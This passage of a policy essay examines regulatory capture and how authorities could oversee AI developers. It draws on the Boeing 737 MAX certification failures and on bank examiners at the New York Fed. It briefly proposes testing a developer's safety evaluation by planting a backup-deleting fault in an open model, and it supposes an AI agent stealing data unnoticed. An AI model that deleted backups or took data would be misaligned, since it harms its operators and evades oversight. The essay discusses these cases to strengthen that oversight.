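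Officials can check whether their agreement with the developer is justified without reading its files. They could alter an open model so that it deletes a backup in the twelfth hour of a run, then put it through the developer's test. If the model passes, the test misses such faults. They could also ask a rival developer's engineers to look for weaknesses in the test. A rival would have a motive to find them, although every developer might prefer an easy test. An authority that makes no such checks would probably agree to a bad test too. If it makes several and they reveal no weaknesses, its agreement is based on evidence.

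The authority also needs the right to change the test and a copy of the code that scores it. Otherwise the developer could make the official standard easier with a software update.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

Aviation provides the best-documented recent case of a regulator that relied on a company's judgement of its own product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers perform some safety checks that it would normally do itself, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing's own employees, called authorised representatives, do this work at the company. AirInsight explains that they have special permission to act on the FAA's behalf when they confirm that a design meets FAA requirements.

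In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which could make it unstable in some situations, so Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing all 157.

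Boeing had given the FAA a great deal of data. But Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, told reporters that Boeing never presented MCAS as a new system, and that staff had agreed at a 2013 meeting not to discuss it outside the company. CBS News reports that calling MCAS new could have led to required simulator training, which might have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its Southwest Airlines contract alone.

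Some authorised representatives knew things the FAA did not. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated MCAS activation, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Boeing did not change the design enough to remove the danger. The investigators also found that Boeing had put undue pressure on these employees. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived such pressure.

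When the FAA's own experts disagreed with Boeing, FAA managers sometimes overruled them "at the behest of Boeing", according to a House committee finding reported in Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). More information did not always help either. After the first crash, the FAA let the aircraft keep flying even though its own analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over about 45 years if nobody changed MCAS, as Good Morning America reports. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

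The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the FAA's poor oversight on regulatory capture. The Democratic majority's staff wrote it, but the charge is fairly strong by Carpenter and Moss's standard. The public has a clear interest in safe aircraft, FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts, and Boeing concealed information and pressured staff. But capture does not explain everything, because Boeing's engineers also made wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, and a completely independent FAA might have shared some of them.

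Even this would probably count as weak capture. Few people would feel safer if nobody certified aircraft, so the sensible response was to repair the system. The number of deaths shows how much harm weak capture can do.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act on its behalf at large manufacturers, and a company that interferes with them risks a fine. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. The FAA must also review the assumptions behind a critical new design feature before delegating work on it, though manufacturers' staff still do much of the checking.

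In February 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that much work remained (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform after Boeing 737*, The Seattle Times). The auditors had found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that the representatives were independent enough of the company. In a plan published the next year, the FAA (2022) still listed confidence in aircraft certification among its main management challenges. An expert panel that the Act created reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against the representatives, but that managers could still retaliate, for example through pay.

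### How far the comparison with AI goes

Boeing presented MCAS, an important new piece of software, as a small change to a familiar aircraft. A developer could similarly change a setting so that a coding agent officials already know can work unattended for a day with deployment credentials, and describe this as an update. An authority that reviews only new models would miss the change. It would be safer to require a fresh review whenever an agent gains the power to do something irreversible without a person's approval.

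The employees are also in a similar position. A developer's engineer who finds a dangerous run needs a way to tell the authority without asking a manager first. The American reforms suggest that this requires both a legal duty to disclose and protection from retaliation, because an engineer who had the duty without the protection might be denied a promotion for obeying it.

A major difference is that the FAA had the power to refuse certification and delegated some of the work to Boeing, while most AI authorities have never had such a power, so developers decide by default. If a country copied the 2020 reforms without first creating a power to refuse, company representatives would be well protected, but the office they reported to could not act on what they told it.

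Aircraft engineers also have established methods for tracing how one faulty sensor affects a whole aircraft. AI developers have no equally reliable methods, so even full disclosure could leave an authority unsure how a fault would affect a system. An AI agent's theft of data might go unnoticed for months, whereas an airliner crash is noticed immediately. An authority overseeing AI would therefore have to depend less on accidents to reveal its mistakes than the FAA did.

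### Bank examiners who stay too long

Boeing's representatives worked for the company, but public officials can also become too deferential, such as the examiners American regulators place inside the largest banks. The finance professor David Beim later told the Senate that in 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked him to study what had gone wrong (Beim, 2014).

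His 27-page report described a culture of groupthink. Common Dreams (2014) recounts that managers weakened findings through consensus and repeated vetting, and that examiners feared contradicting their superiors. According to the report, a number of people also thought supervisors were too deferential to banks. Bloomberg News reported that examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their jobs, and often believed that avoiding confrontation helped.

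A banker who likes an examiner may explain things that no document contains, but the examiner then has something to lose by writing a harsh report. Beim's findings concern the supervisors' habits and don't show that the banks set out to create those habits, so by Carpenter and Moss's standard the findings are better evidence of dependence than of capture.

Rotating examiners is a remedy, because an examiner who leaves every few years has less reason to protect a friendship. But the authority loses some expertise each time. An official who needs six months to learn a developer's systems spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning them. A team of four could replace one member every six months, so that three always knew the systems well. Officials who moved between developers could also compare them, though they would have to keep each company's secrets from the others.

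Rotating examinations between authorities can reveal unnoticed leniency. State and federal regulators take turns examining many American banks on a fixed schedule, and the federal regulators have downgraded banks about twice as often. Because the schedule doesn't depend on a bank's condition, the difference probably comes from the examiners. Two teams could examine a developer's agents in alternate years to allow the same comparison. If one team kept finding half as many faults, someone should investigate the cause.

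Rotation would not have solved all of the New York Fed's problems, because a new examiner's findings would have gone through the same managers. In *Senate Hearing 113-570*, held in 2014, a senator described troubling reports from former employees about the teams at JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, including that their expertise was not valued. An AI authority could let examiners record dissents that their managers can't edit. Such a rule could also have helped the FAA experts who were overruled.

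### What researchers have found in AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in early 2024 about industry influence, mainly in the United States. No country in the study was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy, but they worried about the future. More of them feared weak rules or none than rules that kept out competitors.

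In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important means of influence. Companies set the agenda partly by choosing how to measure safety and by promoting their own policies as models for regulation. One former congressional staffer said that a large company might want the law to require what it already does, so that its competitors have to bear the same costs. The staffer also said that debating technical details with a company was like arguing with the military about its own statistics.

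In nine interviews, experts pointed to companies' control over information, and in seven they pointed to the status that officials give technical experts and executives. One interviewee described executives who dismissed outside experts as out of date and who said that only people who build AI understand it. The claim that only developers can judge how much autonomy is safe may be sincere, but it is also a way to gain influence, and officials who accept it have little reason to develop their own test.

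The interviews are now mainly of historical interest. The sample was small, the interviews recorded opinions about influence, and the European Commission has since gained new powers. Later work has not settled how much capture there is. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), lists 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, but it explicitly does not try to measure the extent of capture. Its categories include companies' violations of copyright and privacy law, which may be serious but need not involve influence over a regulator.

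*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions. The risk of capture is therefore high, but actual capture is hard to measure, because regulators in general lack both agreed measures and unbiased people to apply them, according to an article in ProMarket. AI authorities could at least keep the records that a later investigator would need, such as drafts of each standard and notes of meetings with developers.

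### The cost of keeping developers at a distance

An authority that fears capture may avoid developers altogether, refusing to hire their former staff, use their tests or meet their engineers. This would protect it from accusations of favoritism, but it would know very little. In the earlier example with a mild conflict of interest, an authority that decided with no information lost more than twice as much as one that listened to the developer's biased advice.

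Wei and colleagues similarly regard some industry participation as desirable because it gives regulators expertise and a better view of the technology. The danger arises when the developer is the regulators' only source of information. Officials can safely be on good terms with the developer's engineers if, after hearing the developer's account of a failed run, they also read the log and ask an outside evaluator to repeat the run.

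Keeping an authority at a distance from industry also does not protect it from politicians. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that, besides the risk of capture by industry, the people who run a central AI regulator would have political reasons to hold back or control advanced AI, because it could disrupt much of the existing order. CAISSI's informal reporting to the White House has already raised this concern. A minister who had promised shorter hospital waiting lists might press officials to approve the coding agent, then demand a ban on all such agents after the first accident.

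An authority that knows little is especially vulnerable to this pressure because it has no evidence of its own to resist with. It would help to give its leaders secure terms of office and to publish test results before ministers can ask for changes. But complete independence from politicians would be a mistake, because people who answer to the public should decide how much risk patients bear.

Politicians could set the acceptable risk in law in advance, for instance at one serious outage per thousand days, and leave officials to judge whether each agent stays within that limit. A minister who wanted to approve an agent that exceeded the limit would then have to relax it for every hospital and defend the change in public.
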